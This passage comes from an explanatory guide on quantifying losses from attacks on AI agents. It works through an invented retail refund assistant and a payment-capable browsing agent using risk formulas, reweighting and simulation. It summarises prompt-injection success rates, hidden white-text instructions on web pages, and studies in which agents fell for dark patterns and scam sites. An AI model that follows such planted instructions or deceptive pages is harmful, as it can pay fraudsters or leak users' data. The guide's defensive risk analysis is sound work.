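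Limiting the number of tries helps in Case A but hardly at all in Case B. By Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5, stopping an attacker after 10 tries instead of 100 would lower his chance of success from 63% to about 34%. The retailer can do this by sending a customer to a human after several suspicious requests, although a fraudster with many accounts would get around the limit. The maker of the browsing agent can't count the tries of someone who rewrites his own web page, but it can limit what each success is worth, for example by refusing payments above $50 to a payee the user has never paid before.

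None of these controls works equally well for every loss event. A spending limit does not stop an agent from forwarding a user's private email. Preventing that loss calls for a limit on where the agent may send data, such as a list of approved addresses.

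## Carrying a figure from one setting to another

Nearly every figure so far comes from something other than the two invented agents, such as other companies' systems, an archive of web pages or people with antivirus software. To use one, an analyst has to carry it from a source setting, where it was measured, to a target setting, such as Case A. This works only to the extent that the same causes produce attacks in both settings.

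Attack rates differ between settings mainly because of what an attacker can gain, what an attempt costs him, and whether he can reach the agent. A thief who can make $100 from a shop's assistant and $10,000 from a bank's has more reason to attack the bank's, even if both run on the same model. Before applying a rate to a new setting, it helps to write down how reward, cost and access differ there, and whether each difference makes the rate too high or too low.

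### Employees' prompts and customers' conversations

Check Point's rate of nearly 1% for long malicious payloads probably comes largely from tools that employees use. Attackers who target those tools may be after contracts or passwords worth far more than a $100 refund, but they have to slip their text into an email or a document, because the employee at the keyboard is normally on the company's side. In Case A, anyone with a shop account can message the assistant directly, for free, as often as the shop allows.

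The reward in Case A is therefore lower, but attempts take less effort and access is much easier. A rate from employees' tools is probably too low for direct prompt injection and false refund claims, but probably too high for hostile documents, since shoppers rarely paste in long documents.

The units differ too. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai bought. In that data, the average workplace conversation with an AI tool has about five prompts, and the longest 5% have at least 18. If 1% of prompts were hostile and they occurred at random, a five-prompt conversation would have a 4.9% chance of containing at least one, and an 18-prompt conversation a 17% chance. The retailer should use the length of its own customers' conversations to convert a rate per prompt into a rate per conversation.

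### People and the agents that act for them

Criminals who target people and criminals who target agents often want the same bank accounts, so the reward is similar. The effort differs, because a fraudster on the phone has to persuade each victim separately, while a page that fools one agent may fool thousands of copies. The available methods differ too. An agent can read white text on a white background that its user would never see, but a scammer can't draw it into a months-long romance on a dating site. An attempt rate measured on people therefore underestimates how often agents will face hidden instructions and overestimates how often they will face frauds that depend on a relationship.

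Researchers disagree about whether the rate at which attacks succeed against people can predict the rate at which they succeed against agents. The best evidence comes from tests of dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for extra insurance. Most dark patterns are not crimes, but they let researchers try the same deception on people and agents.

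*SusBench* (2025) added dark patterns to 55 real websites and gave shopping and booking tasks to five agents and 29 people. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks from saved copies of real sites.

| Share of dark patterns that worked | On people | On agents | On agents using GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SusBench* | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% | 31.7% |
| *DECEPTICON*, generated tasks | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% | 70.8% |
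| *DECEPTICON*, real sites | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% | 69.9% |

*SusBench* found no statistically significant differences between people and agents, and it suggests that agents could serve as a proxy for young, well-educated people who often shop online. If so, human data should also be a good substitute for agent data. *DECEPTICON*, however, suggests that human data would understate the agents' risk by about half.

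People did about equally well in both studies, so the disagreement is about the agents. The way Cuvin and colleagues generated their tasks probably doesn't explain it. They had an agent try each task, but only once, to avoid tailoring the dark patterns to it. The rates on real sites were also nearly as high, although agents helped find those. The two studies also ran GPT-5 in different software, but that alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because *SusBench* found the agent program Browser Use about as careful as people, while *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that dark patterns worked on it 69.3% of the time.

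*DECEPTICON* gives little support for estimating the agent rate by multiplying the human rate by a fixed number. Claims that a product was popular worked on 18% of people and 60% to 94% of agents, while hidden extras worked on 55% of people and 50% to 86% of agents, so the multiplier would have to range from about 0.9 to more than 5. In *SusBench*, fake popularity claims worked on agents only 6% to 7% of the time, slightly less often than on people.

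All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer test covers outright fraud, which is closer to Case B. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and sent agents to them with ordinary requests, such as booking a rental. Depending on the model, agents completed the harmful step in 11% to 35% of tasks. They went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

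Wu and colleagues didn't test people on the same sites, so their results can't settle the dispute, but they show why an agent's success rate needs its own measurement. Adding one sentence to the user's request to warn that some websites may be scams lowered the deception rate by 24 percentage points across three models. The agents also recognised 97% of the scam sites when asked directly whether a site was a scam. How easily the same model is deceived can therefore depend on how the user words a task, and a survey of human victims doesn't measure that effect.

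Even these rates may be too low for some actual fraudulent shops. The researchers made sure that every site in the study showed a sign of the fraud before the final step, whereas an actual fraudulent shop may look normal until the order fails to arrive.

For Case B, the share of fake shops that fool the agent should come from tests on agents, even if the number of shops it encounters comes from data on people.

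### One country or industry and another

An attacker's rewards differ between countries because people have different amounts of money and different ways to pay. Costs differ because the attacker may need another language, and access differs because people use different services. A total from a large, rich country will usually be too high for a small one, while a rate per person can be too high or too low.

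*Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) examined 1.2 billion emails that Gmail had flagged as phishing or malware between April and August 2020. Users in the United States received the most, but users in 16 other countries had higher average odds of receiving at least one in a given week. The odds were 2.20 times the US level in Australia and 2.64 times in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

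The weekly figures behind those averages varied widely, with standard deviations of 3.12 for Australia and 3.87 for Congo, both larger than the averages themselves. An analyst with only one week of data could have ranked the countries in almost any order. The hostile emails also differed in language: most worldwide were in English, but 78% of those to users in Japan were in Japanese. Language models have since made translation very cheap, so a country's language may protect its people less now than it did in 2020.

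Industries differ for similar reasons. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* describes a survey of 500 fraud and security leaders by Darwinium, a company that sells fraud prevention. Among banks, 57% had faced deepfakes, such as cloned voices, more than once in the past year, compared with 33% of e-commerce firms. Darwinium's chief growth officer said that a bank has to verify a person, while a shop mostly has to verify a card. A bank's figure for impersonation is therefore likely to be too high for Case A. Bank figures are no guide to false refund claims, because banks don't ship parcels that can go missing.

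### Last year and next year

The reward for attacking agents can rise within a year as more users let their agents pay for things. Attempts take less effort when criminals share a text that works, and agents gain access to more whenever a developer adds a tool. These changes tend to make last year's attempt rate too low. Last year's success rate is more likely to be too high if the company has moved to a newer model, since recent models resist attacks better. The two errors partly cancel out when an analyst multiplies the rates, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

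A short record can be badly misleading. In the Gmail data, attacks sometimes rose by 500% from one week to the next. Until 20 July 2020, Gmail flagged fewer than 500,000 malware emails a week. Then Emotet, a network of hijacked computers, became active again, and the weekly count reached 224 million, over 400 times as many. A forecast based on the spring figures would not have predicted this increase.

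Simoiu and colleagues caution against applying their results outside the Covid-19 period. Google's own summary of the study, however, describes the overall patterns as largely stable over time, even though attackers pick different users each week. Both can be right if the stable patterns concern how attackers work, such as running short campaigns against small groups. Such patterns help with choosing what to test, but not with predicting how many attacks will come.

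### Reweighting by group

Some differences between settings are only differences in who is there. Suppose another shop has measured attempts against its own assistant and found 2 per 1,000 conversations from established accounts and 10 per 1,000 from new ones. If the retailer in Case A expects the same rate within each group, it can recalculate the total for its own mix of customers:

**target rate = sum of (group rate × target share)**

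| | Share from established accounts | Share from new accounts | Calculation | Attempts per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other shop | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 | 3.6 |
| Case A | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 | 7.6 |

With 2 million conversations a year, Case A would face 15,200 attempts. Applying the other shop's overall rate would have given 7,200, less than half as many.

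The same method works for success rates. Agents in *ScamWorld* fell for 28% of the scams that asked for payments and 2% of those that asked for passwords or card details. Most of the scams asked for payments, so the overall rate was about 22%. If 20% of the scam sites that the agents in Case B met asked for a payment and the rest asked for passwords or card details, the rate would be 0.2 × 28% + 0.8 × 2%, or 7.2%.

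Reweighting matters only if the groups differ a lot, and in the Gmail study some did. These are the average odds of receiving a hostile email in a given week, compared with a reference group:

| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Address exposed in a data breach | Not exposed | 5.20 |
| Very active Gmail user | Inactive user | 5.18 |
| Account recovery method set up | None set up | 2.34 |
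| Aged 55 to 64 | Aged 18 to 24 | 1.64 |
| Uses only a phone | Uses several kinds of device | 0.80 |

A company that knew only its users' ages would gain little from reweighting. One that knew how many had appeared in a data breach could gain much more, although this ratio also varied widely from week to week.

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates only when the rates are low. If attackers reach 1% of unexposed users in a week, an odds ratio of 5.20 means they reach about 5% of exposed users, five times the rate. If they reach 30% of unexposed users, the same odds ratio gives 69%, only 2.3 times the rate. Each ratio also compares users who are alike in every other respect that the study measured. People whose addresses have leaked may also be more active, so the raw gap between exposed and unexposed users could be larger than the ratio suggests. The formula needs the raw rate in each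 group, which the study doesn't publish.

Akamai reports a similar finding for AI tools at work. It says that the top 5% of users, whom it calls "power users", create disproportionate security exposure, and that a small group generates the majority of interactions. It doesn't give the size of that majority, but its other figures set limits on the top 5%'s share. The average user had 36 conversations, so 100 users would have 3,600. The five heaviest users had at least 144 each, which makes at least 720 in total, or 20%. Half of the users had 12 or fewer, so the 45 between that half and the top five had roughly 12 or more each, which leaves at most about 85% for the top five. The top 5% may therefore account for a majority of conversations, but we can't confirm this from the published figures.

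These figures also measure use, not attacks, but they are a good reason to measure exposure per conversation or per page instead of per user. If an agent in Case B reads 20,000 pages a year for one user and 200 for another, a rate per page already accounts for the difference, whereas a rate per user needs reweighting whenever the share of heavy users changes.

### What reweighting assumes

The formula is old, but its conditions for validity are easy to overlook. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study what they call transportability, the conditions under which a result from one population can be carried to another. They mostly discuss the effects of treatments in experiments, but note that the method can also help transfer ordinary statistical findings.

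In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can estimate the effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. The calculation is the same as the one for new and established accounts, and both assume that the rates within groups are the same in both settings.

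Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that nobody recorded age, only language skills, which increase with age but don't affect how people respond to the treatment. If average skills differ between the two cities because New Yorkers are older, the treatment may work differently there, and the result needs adjusting. If New Yorkers are the same age and simply learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by language skills would introduce an error. The data on skills can look identical in both situations, so choosing between them requires knowing why the skills differ.

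Account age in Case A could mislead in the same way. At the other shop, new accounts may have a high rate because fraudsters keep opening them after the shop closes their old ones. Suppose 70% of Case A's conversations come from new accounts because the retailer opened its online shop last year, and its customers are otherwise like the other shop's. The right rate is then 3.6 per 1,000, and reweighting wrongly raises it to 7.6. If fraudsters opened many of Case A's new accounts, 7.6 is closer to the right rate and could even be too low.

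The retailer can look for the reason before it reweights. It could check how many of its new accounts share a delivery address or a payment card with an account it has already closed. If hardly any do, the other shop's rate for new accounts probably doesn't apply.

### When attackers choose their targets

Attackers choose their targets, but reweighting treats an attack rate as a property of the customers, like their response to a drug. Suppose a group of fraudsters makes 20,000 attempts a year, spread evenly over ten similar shops. If nine of the shops start checking refund claims by phone, the fraudsters may take all 20,000 attempts to the tenth. The tenth shop's attack rate would then rise tenfold, even though its customers and assistant have not changed.

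Terrorism researchers have argued about this problem for years. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains that a thinking adversary looks for places where weaknesses and consequences are large. The chance of an attack, its chance of success and the damage it does therefore depend on one another, so an analyst can't simply multiply three separate estimates. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already criticised this multiplication, which closely resembles the formula a × s × L.

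According to the National Research Council, analysts overstate a defence's value if they forget that attackers can switch targets, and understate it if they forget that a visible defence may deter attackers altogether.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an estimate can become wrong because the attacker knows it. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two because he expects defences there, so the attacks that the experts considered most likely have no chance of happening.

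The National Research Council calls the use of probabilities for deliberate attacks controversial and notes that some experts accept them for narrowly defined scenarios. The objection to using them is also weaker for everyday fraud than for terrorism. A retailer sees thousands of fraud attempts a year from many unconnected people, so it can measure a rate and notice when it changes. But last year's rate elsewhere is a poor guide to attacks by a skilled group that is looking for the easiest shop in the country to target.

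One remedy is to bracket the figure with two sources that probably err in opposite directions. For hostile pages in Case B, the GitHub search found 43 attacks in 142.7 million posts, or 0.3 per million, which is probably too low because the researchers counted only hidden text that they had confirmed by hand as an attack. The web search found 8 pages per million with instructions of any kind, which is probably too high for real attacks because most of the instructions were harmless. Together they suggest between 300 and 8,000 attempts a year from ordinary browsing. Neither source covers pages that criminals push up the search results, so this range leaves out attacks from those pages.

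Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows, which they call an uncertainty set, instead of choosing one. In their example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with 60%. A defender who doesn't consider what the attacker might find out is certain he will choose plan B. But if the attacker can test plan B in advance, he has a 40% chance of finding that it won't work and switching to plan A. If he can test both plans, and prefers A when both would work, the chance that he chooses A is 30%. The probability that he chooses plan A is 0%, 30% or 40%, depending on what he can learn, and a careful defender picks the protection with the smallest worst-case loss across all three.

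A criminal who tests a hostile page on his own copy of the browsing agent is doing this kind of research, so the range for Case B should allow for it.

A hierarchical model allows for differences between settings by treating each shop's rate as one draw from a wider spread of rates, which it estimates from the differences between shops. Suppose three other shops each recorded 100,000 conversations and found 2, 4 and 9 attempts per 1,000. The model's range for a new shop would be at least as wide as 2 to 9. Pooling the conversations as one sample would give 5 per 1,000 with a margin of error of only about 0.3, but none of the three shops falls between 4.7 and 5.3, so there is no reason to expect Case A to do so. Data from ten more shops could narrow the hierarchical model's range, but more conversations from the same three would hardly change it.

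**Modelling the attacker's decision.** *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) describes a method in which the defender works out which attack would benefit the attacker most under each possible defence. Because the defender is unsure of the attacker's aims and costs, the method gives a probability for each attack.

A simple version for Case A covers only whether a false refund claim is worth making. With a $100 limit and a 2% chance of success, a claim brings in $2 on average. Suppose the value would-be fraudsters put on their time and risk is spread evenly from $0 to $10 per claim. About 20% of them would find a claim worthwhile. If the retailer raised the limit to $500, the average gain would be $10, and nearly all of them would find it worthwhile. Attempts would rise about fivefold and the loss per success could also rise fivefold, so total losses might rise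 25-fold. The costs in this example are invented, but it shows why an attempt rate from a shop with a $100 limit can't simply be applied to one with a $500 limit.

### When to leave a figure out

Pearl and Bareinboim describe an extreme case in which an analyst has no reason to believe that two populations share any mechanism. Nothing learned in one then carries over to the other. In practice, a figure should stay out of the estimate if the answer to any of these questions is no:

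1. Could the same event happen in the target setting, and would it be an attack there?
2. Would attackers have a similar reward, cost and access, or can the analyst at least tell which way the differences push the rate?
3. Can the analyst convert the figure to the target's unit of exposure?
4. Does the figure narrow the range that the analyst would have guessed without it?

Check Point's share of high-risk prompts fails the first question for both invented agents because it doesn't involve an attacker. The deepfake survey fails the third for Case A because a share of companies can't be converted into a rate per conversation. Gen's count of card-stealing code on checkout pages passes all four for Case B, where the number of checkout visits links the two settings.

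The last question is the easiest to skip. To answer it, an analyst can write down a range before looking at the figure, say 100 to 10,000 attempts a year. If the figure gives an estimate of 2,000 but could be wrong by a factor of 20 either way, the new range is 100 to 40,000. This is wider than the original range, so the figure adds only an appearance of precision. The analyst should then leave it out and keep the original range, labeled as a guess, rather than enter zero.

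## Calculating the estimate and its range

The evidence usually supports only a range for each input in the formula N × a × s × L. The retailer in Case A can read N, its 2 million conversations a year, from its logs. The other three inputs are assumptions, and each could be too high or too low by a factor of five or more. By calculating with these ranges, the retailer can see how uncertain the estimate is and which input causes most of the uncertainty.

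### Case A's three assumptions

The ranges below are 90% ranges, which means the retailer sees a 5% chance that the true value is under the range and a 5% chance that it is over it.

| Input | Assumed 90% range | What makes it plausible |
|---|---|---|
| a, attempts per conversation | 0.01% to 0.5% | Detection rates from workplace tools, and common sense |
| s, success rate per attempt | 0.1% to 3% | Tests of models by their developers and by outsiders |
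| L, average loss per success | $50 to $5,000 | The refund limit, order values and the cost of small data leaks |

The first range has the weakest support because there seems to be no published count of how often customers attack a shop's assistant. The assistant handles about 5,500 conversations a day. If 0.01% of them were attacks, there would be roughly one every other day, which is very few for a service that can pay out money. At 0.5%, there would be 27 attempts a day. Correcting Check Point's figure for the false-alarm rate assumed earlier gives about 0.6% of prompts, but that figure probably comes mostly from employees' tools, so it shows only that 0.5% isn't absurd.

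The evidence for s is that direct injections succeeded against one recent OpenAI model 0.01% of the time, while attackers in the public competition succeeded in 3.2% of attempts against a mix of older models. The assumed low end is 0.1%, ten times the OpenAI figure, because a fraudster can send several messages in a conversation or simply lie. If many attempts are lies about missing parcels, even 3% is too low, and those attempts need a separate estimate.

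The average loss, L, can be $5,000 despite the $100 refund limit because it covers every kind of successful attack, including leaks of customers' data. If one successful attack in 50 exposed other people's records and cost $250,000 to investigate and settle, that alone would bring the average to $5,000. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), a study of publicly recorded security incidents, suggests that such costs are possible. In its most recent data, incidents of accidental disclosure or insider misuse had a median loss of $6,900, but one in ten cost more than $1.6 million.

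Insurers can't supply much better figures yet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calculates an insurer's expected loss in nearly the same way, as severity × probability × usage, and predicts that claims tables will go out of date quickly. Xu, Dai and colleagues note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) that closed claim histories for AI agents do not exist. They also argue that the same model can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another, so a different company's average loss is a poor substitute for L even if both use the same model.

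### Combining the ranges

Multiplying the three low ends together, and then the three high ends, gives a range of $10 to $1.5 million a year, which is far too wide for a 90% range. All three inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction to produce a result near either end, and the chance of a result below $10 is only about one in 400.

A better method treats each input as lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity can't be negative and is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it. This suits inputs that an analyst knows only to within some factor. Lognormal quantities are also easy to multiply, because their product is lognormal too.

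**1. The median of each input** is the square root of its low value times its high value. For attempts, √(0.01% × 0.5%) is 0.071%. The medians for s and L are 0.55% and $500.

**2. Find the spread of each input.** The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so:

**σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29**

This gives 1.19 for a, 1.03 for s and 1.40 for L.

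**3. Multiply the medians.** Two million conversations × 0.071% is about 1,400 attempts. At a 0.55% success rate, about 8 succeed. At $500 each, the successful attempts cost about $3,900 a year.

**4. Combined spread.** If the inputs are independent, the squared spread of the yearly loss is the sum of their squared spreads, 1.41 + 1.07 + 1.96 = 4.44. The spread is the square root of that, 2.11.

**5. Finding the ends of the range** Each end is 1.645 standard deviations from the median, a factor of e^(1.645 × 2.11), or about 32. Dividing the median of $3,900 by 32 gives about $120, and multiplying gives about $124,000.

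The 90% range for the average yearly loss is therefore $120 to $124,000. Without L, the same steps give a range of about 0.6 to 100 successful attacks a year.

### Why the mean is nine times the median

The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median × e^(σ²/2). Here, e^2.22 is about 9.2, so the mean is about $36,000. The mean is higher than the median because errors by the same factor in each direction don't cancel out in dollars. A true loss 32 times higher than the median would cost the retailer about $120,000 more, while one 32 times lower would save it less than $4,000.

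A budget for expected costs should use the mean. Suppose a group owns 100 shops like this one, each with its own assistant. Budgeting the median for each shop would set aside $390,000 in total, but the group should expect losses of about $3.6 million, because a few shops will lose far more than the median. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out that expected losses add up correctly even when the losses depend on one another. Adding medians generally gives too low a total when losses are this skewed.

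The median is still useful to a manager who asks what the loss will probably be. There is about an 85% chance that the true average is below $36,000, so the budget will probably be too large, but it could also be much too small. A retailer that needs cash for a bad outcome should look at the top of the range. Xu and colleagues' insurance premium combines the expected loss with a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which is about $480,000 in Case A.

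Real losses have a similar shape. The median loss in the Cyentia Institute's data for 2015 to 2024 was $603,000, and the mean was $14 million, 23 times as high. But a lognormal curve fitted to the median and the 95th percentile, $32 million, predicts a mean of about $11 million, a fifth below the actual one. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which recommends fitting a lognormal this way, warns that the curve understates the most extreme losses.

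The mean also depends heavily on outcomes for which the retailer has no evidence. About two thirds of the $36,000 mean comes from the worst 5% of outcomes, all above $124,000. If the yearly loss were capped at $500,000, the mean would fall to $26,000 while the median stayed the same. The mean should therefore always be reported with the range.

### Which input to measure next

The squared spreads show how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. L accounts for 44% of it, the attempt rate for 32% and the success rate for 24%. The next table shows what would happen if the retailer learned that one input exactly equaled its assumed median.

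| Input that the retailer knows exactly | 90% range for the yearly loss | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 to $124,000 | $36,000 |
| Success rate | $190 to $79,000 | $21,000 |
| Attempt rate | $220 to $68,000 | $18,000 |
| Average loss | $290 to $52,000 | $13,000 |

L is the best input to measure next. The retailer can do much of this without running attacks, by finding out what a redirected parcel costs, how many refunds one account can collect, and what its lawyers would charge to deal with a small leak. It could instead reduce L, for example by limiting refunds per customer. Testing the success rate would reduce the uncertainty less, but it might take only a few days, so the retailer could reasonably do that too.

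None of the three inputs dominates the uncertainty, and this may be common. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks in which criminals use AI, such as phishing and ransomware. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. The models' numbers don't transfer to Case A, which concerns attacks on AI agents, but the structure is nearly identical.

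The calculation assumed that the inputs are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, states that most current risk models make this assumption and rarely have good grounds for it. In Case A, higher payouts could attract more attempts. If the logarithms of the attempt rate and the average loss had a correlation of 0.5, the median would still be $3,900, but the range would widen to $66 to $226,000 and the mean would more than double, to $82,000.

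Modelling every such link isn't practical, because three inputs form three pairs but ten form 45. This is a good reason to keep the formula short. Jackson and colleagues also favour using several models with different assumptions, partly because the same safeguard may help most in each model even when the dollar estimates differ.

### A failure that hits every customer at once

The estimate so far covers attacks that succeed one at a time. The retailer also has to consider a single failure that exposes all its customers, such as a theft of access tokens like the one at Drift or a missing check in the code around the assistant. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $5 million. That adds an expected loss of $50,000 a year, more than the $36,000 from everyday attacks, and brings the total to $86,000.

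The 90% range barely reflects this scenario, because an event with a 1% chance falls outside it. Including the failure would raise the top of the range only from $124,000 to about $154,000. A list of loss amounts, each with the chance of exceeding it, shows the risk much better. The figures below are based on an everyday loss that stays steady from year to year.

| Yearly loss above | Everyday attacks only | With the shared failure |
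|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 74% | 74% |
| $10,000 | 33% | 33% |
| $100,000 | 6% | 7% |
| $1 million | 0.4% | 1.4% |

A larger customer base doesn't dilute the risk either. Xu and colleagues show that when one failure can hit everyone, the variance of the average loss per customer doesn't fall to zero as the number of customers grows. With a probability q of the shared failure, it approaches:

**q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)²**

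If a failure costs $100 per customer, q is 1% and everyday losses are negligible, the expected loss is $1 per customer. The standard deviation stays near $10 per customer whether there are 50,000 customers or 50 million.

**Limits of threat reports.** Threat reports count common events across many systems, so they can help the retailer estimate everyday losses but not the shared failure, which is rare and depends on a few details of one system. For example, if a security vendor announces that blocked prompt injections have doubled, and the figure is sound and applies to shops, the retailer might double its estimate of everyday losses. But the announcement doesn't show whether the retailer's password-reset code checks email addresses or how well its chat supplier guards its tokens.

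The retailer's own history is also too limited to show that the yearly chance of a failure is below 1%. To conclude that with 95% confidence, the retailer would need records of about 300 comparable assistant-years without a failure, because even at a yearly chance of 1%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no failures over that many assistant-years.

There is better evidence for the size of the loss than for its probability. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost at $4.99 million for a data breach and $5.89 million for a security incident involving prompt injection against a company's AI. The US average for a data breach was $11.5 million, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). All 602 organisations IBM studied had suffered breaches, so its data can inform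 the $5 million loss figure but not the 1% probability.

News reports are a worse source because journalists mostly cover large breaches. When the Cyentia Institute looked at 2024 incidents found through the news-monitoring service Feedly, the median loss was $28.5 million, 30 times the median for that year in its main database.

The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical retailer has a 7.3% chance of at least one significant security incident a year. A lognormal distribution fitted to its retail loss figures implies that about 22% of incidents cost more than $5 million, or about 11% using only the latest figures. Multiplying these shares by 7.3% suggests a yearly chance of 0.8% to 1.6% of a loss that large from a security incident of any cause. Both inputs are probably too high, because the institute counts only organisations that have had an incident at some time, and companies are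 more likely to disclose large losses.

A 1% chance from the assistant alone therefore looks high. Baker Donelson reports that 21% of the breaches in IBM's study involved AI systems. Applying that share gives a rough annual chance of 0.2% to 0.3%, which would reduce the amount the scenario adds from $50,000 to between $10,000 and $15,000. However, the incident data mostly predate shop assistants that can issue refunds, so 1% is defensible as a cautious assumption. The retailer should show the result under both assumptions.

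To inform the scenario further, the retailer can list the components its customers share, such as the model, the chat supplier, the access tokens and the account software, and work out how much data or money each could expose. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents affecting several organisations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, which accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. This is a good reason to start with suppliers. A code review and a timed drill in switching the assistant off would also help, since Meta's faulty tool harmed people for more than six weeks before anyone stopped it.

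Insurers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that hurricane damage grows with a measurable physical force, while the failure of a widely used AI provider spreads differently. Insurers have no measurement equivalent to wind speed for estimating the losses from such a failure.

*R-BED* offers a way to use the scenario without a probability. The company estimates a "stressed loss", which is the cost of a severe but plausible event with its assumptions written down, and asks whether it could survive that loss. The retailer would ask whether it could find $5 million, and whether its insurance would pay if an AI assistant caused the loss. It can answer both questions without deciding whether the probability is 0.2% or 1%.

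### Using expert judgement

When there isn't enough data, analysts ask experts for ranges. They usually use the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) traces to the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts privately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their figures, usually over several rounds. Privacy keeps the most senior or talkative person from setting the answer.

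A full three-round study typically takes three to four months. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts to estimate how severe various AI harms might be over five years, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The retailer can use a much smaller study. It could ask five people who know its fraud cases, support desk, software, legal costs and security tests to give a best guess, a low value and a high value for each input. They would then discuss the largest disagreements and answer again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a similar procedure, called IDEA.

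Murray and colleagues used this approach with nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI affects ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but others were still confident. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and may have overlooked the baseline. The team doesn't recommend using its exact numbers for decisions yet.

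When Murray and colleagues combine the experts' estimates, they take all the inputs for each calculation from the same person, a method that is easy to copy. An expert who expects many attempts may also expect most of them to be clumsy. Combining that expert's attempt rate with a colleague's high success rate would produce a scenario neither of them believes in.

Language models can also make the estimates in place of experts. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of models to predict how well AI agents would score on three security tests, and the average predictions of the two most advanced models were off by only about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. But the panels' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Murray and colleagues found that models' estimates of probabilities were close to those of human experts, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70%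 lower. Models may be useful for a first draft of the inputs, but their ranges need to be widened.

Ranges that are too narrow distort the mean most. If the $50 to $5,000 range for L is an 80% range mislabelled as 90%, the median in Case A doesn't change, but the mean rises from $36,000 to $67,000. A simple check is to give the experts 20 questions with known answers and ask for a 90% range for each. If only 12 of the ranges contain the answer, the experts' other ranges are probably too narrow as well.

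In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of this kind of model, one reader guessed that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better than splitting the risk into parts. For the retailer, that would mean asking how much it will lose next year. This takes little effort to try, and if the answer is $500,000 while the calculation gives $36,000, one of them needs correcting. With the calculation, people who disagree can see whether they disagree about the number of attempts, the success rate or the cost.

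### Simulation

The neat formula works only because Case A multiplies three independent lognormal inputs. It fails if the retailer adds several kinds of loss, applies a refund limit or lets the inputs influence one another. Simulation, often called the Monte Carlo method, handles all of these by playing out many possible years:

1. Draw a random value for each of a, s and L from its range.
2. Multiply N, a and s to get the average number of successes a year, then draw an actual number for the year.
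3. Draw a cost for each success, spread around L, and apply any limits.
4. Add $5 million in 1% of the years.
5. Repeat this 100,000 times and sort the yearly totals.

The sorted totals show how often the loss exceeds any given amount. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* calls this a loss exceedance curve, and the table of amounts above is a small version of one.

The second step accounts for chance variation from year to year, which the formula left out. The range of $120 to $124,000 describes only the average yearly loss. If the retailer averages 7.7 successful attacks a year, and they occur independently, a single year will usually have between 3 and 13. Over the whole range of assumptions, there is about a 9% chance of a year with no successful attacks, so a 90% range for next year's actual loss starts at zero.

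Counts of independent incidents follow a Poisson distribution, but real incidents tend to cluster. In Peters and Eian's study of ordinary computers, about 106 of roughly 79,000 machines were in a security incident in an average week. If incidents were independent and equally likely every week, the weekly share of machines affected would nearly always be between 0.11% and 0.16%, but it ranged from 0.06% to 0.27%. Peters and Eian suggest simulating which machines fail together instead of treating each one separately. The retailer could do the same with groups of fraudsters who share a trick.

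A simulation needs many runs when rare, large losses matter. With the three lognormal inputs, the simulated mean would typically be off by about $10,000 after 1,000 runs and about $1,000 after 100,000. More runs reduce only this sampling error and don't correct for a wrong assumed range for L.

### Case B: a low and a high estimate

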